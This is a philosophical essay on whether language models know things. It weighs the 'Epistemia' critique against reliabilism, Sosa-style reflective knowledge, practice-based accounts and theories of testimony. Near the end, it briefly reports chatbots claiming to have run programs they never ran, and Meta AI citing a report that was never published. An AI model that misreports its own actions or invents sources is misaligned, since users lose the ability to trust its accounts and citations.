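Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc think that language models don't know things themselves, even with retrieval and tools. They divide human judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" at each, where a model does something different. People start from perception and social contact, interpret whole situations, and draw on experience, goals, causal reasoning, a sense of their own uncertainty, and values, whereas models start from text, split it into tokens and apply statistical associations. They say retrieval and tools make such a system "more convincing rather than more knowing", because its answers look more reliable but it still can't form, test or revise beliefs. They use the term Epistemia for when plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that users feel they know something without having judged it.

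Some of these claims can be tested, and a few have not held up well. For example, they claim that language models have no internal measure of uncertainty and can't refrain from answering. But GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and GPT-5 mini declined most of the questions in the FACTS recall test. The claim about users has better support, since people click on fewer ordinary search results when Google shows an AI summary. (That doesn't prove they have stopped judging what they read.)

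Better accuracy can't refute the idea of Epistemia, because the condition is supposed to persist even when every answer is right. This makes sense as a claim about users, who can accept a correct answer without thinking, but it is harder to defend as a claim about what the system knows. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves propose testing whether a system's conclusions follow interventions and whether it declines to answer when it should. They add that evaluators should examine the reliability of the whole process that produces an answer. Tools could add to what a system knows under a theory of knowledge that uses a similar standard.

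The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed reliabilism, which in its simplest form defines knowledge as true belief from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who recognises a friend's face knows who it is, even if they can't explain how. Now suppose a text-only model guesses the month in which an agency made a decision about a drug, and is right one time in twelve. With search, the same model is right nine times in ten. Both versions might answer "October", but for a reliabilist the guess can't be knowledge, while the answer from search might be.

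The theory still requires belief. If Shanahan's caution is justified for a particular system, its answers are reliable only in the way a good thermometer's readings are. It is also unclear which process to assess. A model may recall references reliably in a large field but not in a small one. Researchers can measure the error rate for each description of the process, but they can't determine by measurement which description is right or how low the error rate has to be. An agent that names the right gene from memory may know the answer by this standard, but it doesn't know it from the data file.

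Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, agrees that reliability is necessary but thinks it isn't enough. Following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, Hila separates animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, from reflective knowledge, which also requires understanding the reasons for a claim. On this account, language models have something like animal knowledge at best, and reliably pass on what people have already justified. Hila also argues that they have no access to the facts themselves, partly because people control the data they learn from. Hila's last point describes a text-only model well but doesn't fit a system that can read a thermometer.

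In one of Hila's examples of reflective knowledge, some people accept a theorem because they trust the proof, while others have followed its steps and understand why it is true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is an awkward case for this view. Nobody can read all 17 million lines, but several independent programs have checked them. A reliabilist can say that people who rely on those checks know that the hypothesis is true. Hila allows communities to share the work of justification, so that most members can simply trust the experts, but here no expert has followed the whole proof either. More checking could make an error even less likely, but it couldn't show whether knowledge requires understanding.

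### Is the model the right thing to judge?

In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept Quattrociocchi and colleagues' warning about plausible language but consider the comparison behind it unfair, because it sets people supported by instruments, archives and institutions against a model stripped of its tools and users. Without that support, people also mistake correlations for causes and express too much confidence. Human knowledge is often reliable because others keep records, repeat experiments and criticise the results.

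For Cabitza and Colombo, what entitles people to rely on a claim comes from this whole practice, not from any individual's mind. A telescope doesn't perceive anything, yet astronomers learn from it because they have ways of checking and interpreting what it shows. The same goes for language models. Suppose two clinicians use the same model, and one just asks it a question. The other uses software that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. This clinician must also verify and countersign each statement before it enters the patient's record, and so has much better grounds for relying on the result.

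This explains well how retrieval can improve what people know without giving the model a mind. It also implies that fewer errors should reach the record with the guideline software, which can be tested. The benefit could disappear if clinicians sign without reading. But a trial that counts errors can't show whether the clinician, the hospital or the practice as a whole has the knowledge.

The comparison with a telescope works less well for agents, because they can choose what to look at and write up the findings. Anthropic's agents, for example, had to decide for themselves which enzymes were interesting. The longer an agent works between human checks, the less the surrounding practice can justify its intermediate conclusions. People can still test the final result, as mathematicians did with the Riemann proof.

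### Whose knowledge does a system pass on?

Much of what a search system supplies is testimony from other people. On one traditional view, speakers can pass on only knowledge that they have themselves. If a chatbot has no beliefs, then on this view it has no knowledge to pass on, and nobody could learn from its testimony that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has challenged this view with the case of a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately. The pupils seem to gain knowledge that the teacher lacks. If Lackey is right, a speaker's reliability can matter more than their beliefs, and a chatbot could pass on knowledge without having any, much as Hila suggests. The people who found something out would have the knowledge, and so would the users who learn it through the chatbot.

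Sometimes, though, nobody knew the answer before the system produced it. In the FACTS question about three Olympic boxers, the people who wrote the relevant pages knew the separate birth years, but perhaps none of them had added them up. Either the system knew the sum, or the first user to read the answer was the first to know it. The second option is acceptable for a pocket calculator, but it is harder to accept when an agent combines hundreds of pages into a conclusion that none of their writers had reached.

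A system might also gain knowledge from testimony. Chalmers considers a pure thinker with language that receives the message "I am conscious". It could at least know that it had received those words, and on some theories of testimony it could also know that someone else was conscious. In the same way, it could learn scientific laws and much of history. This again assumes that the system can think and believe.

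Theories of testimony disagree about when a listener may trust a speaker. Followers of David Hume think listeners need evidence that reports of that kind are usually true, while followers of Thomas Reid think listeners may trust a speaker unless they have a reason for doubt. For chatbots, the two views lead to much the same advice. Chatbots' accuracy varies greatly from topic to topic, and some have claimed to run programs that they never ran, so even Reid's followers have reason to doubt them. Error rates for each topic would give Hume's followers the evidence they require and help Reid's followers judge when to be suspicious. Those rates wouldn't settle whether people who speak to each other owe one another some trust from the start.

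Some philosophers add that a speaker who makes a claim to someone also vouches for it, so the listener can hold the speaker responsible if it turns out to be false. Nobody can hold a language model responsible in this sense. Cabitza and Colombo assign responsibility to people and organisations, such as the clinician who signs the record. A user who opens a cited page can rely on its author to vouch for what it says, but an answer from parametric memory has no identifiable person behind it. A false citation can even point to a source that doesn't exist, as when Meta AI cited a report that *Le Point* had never published.
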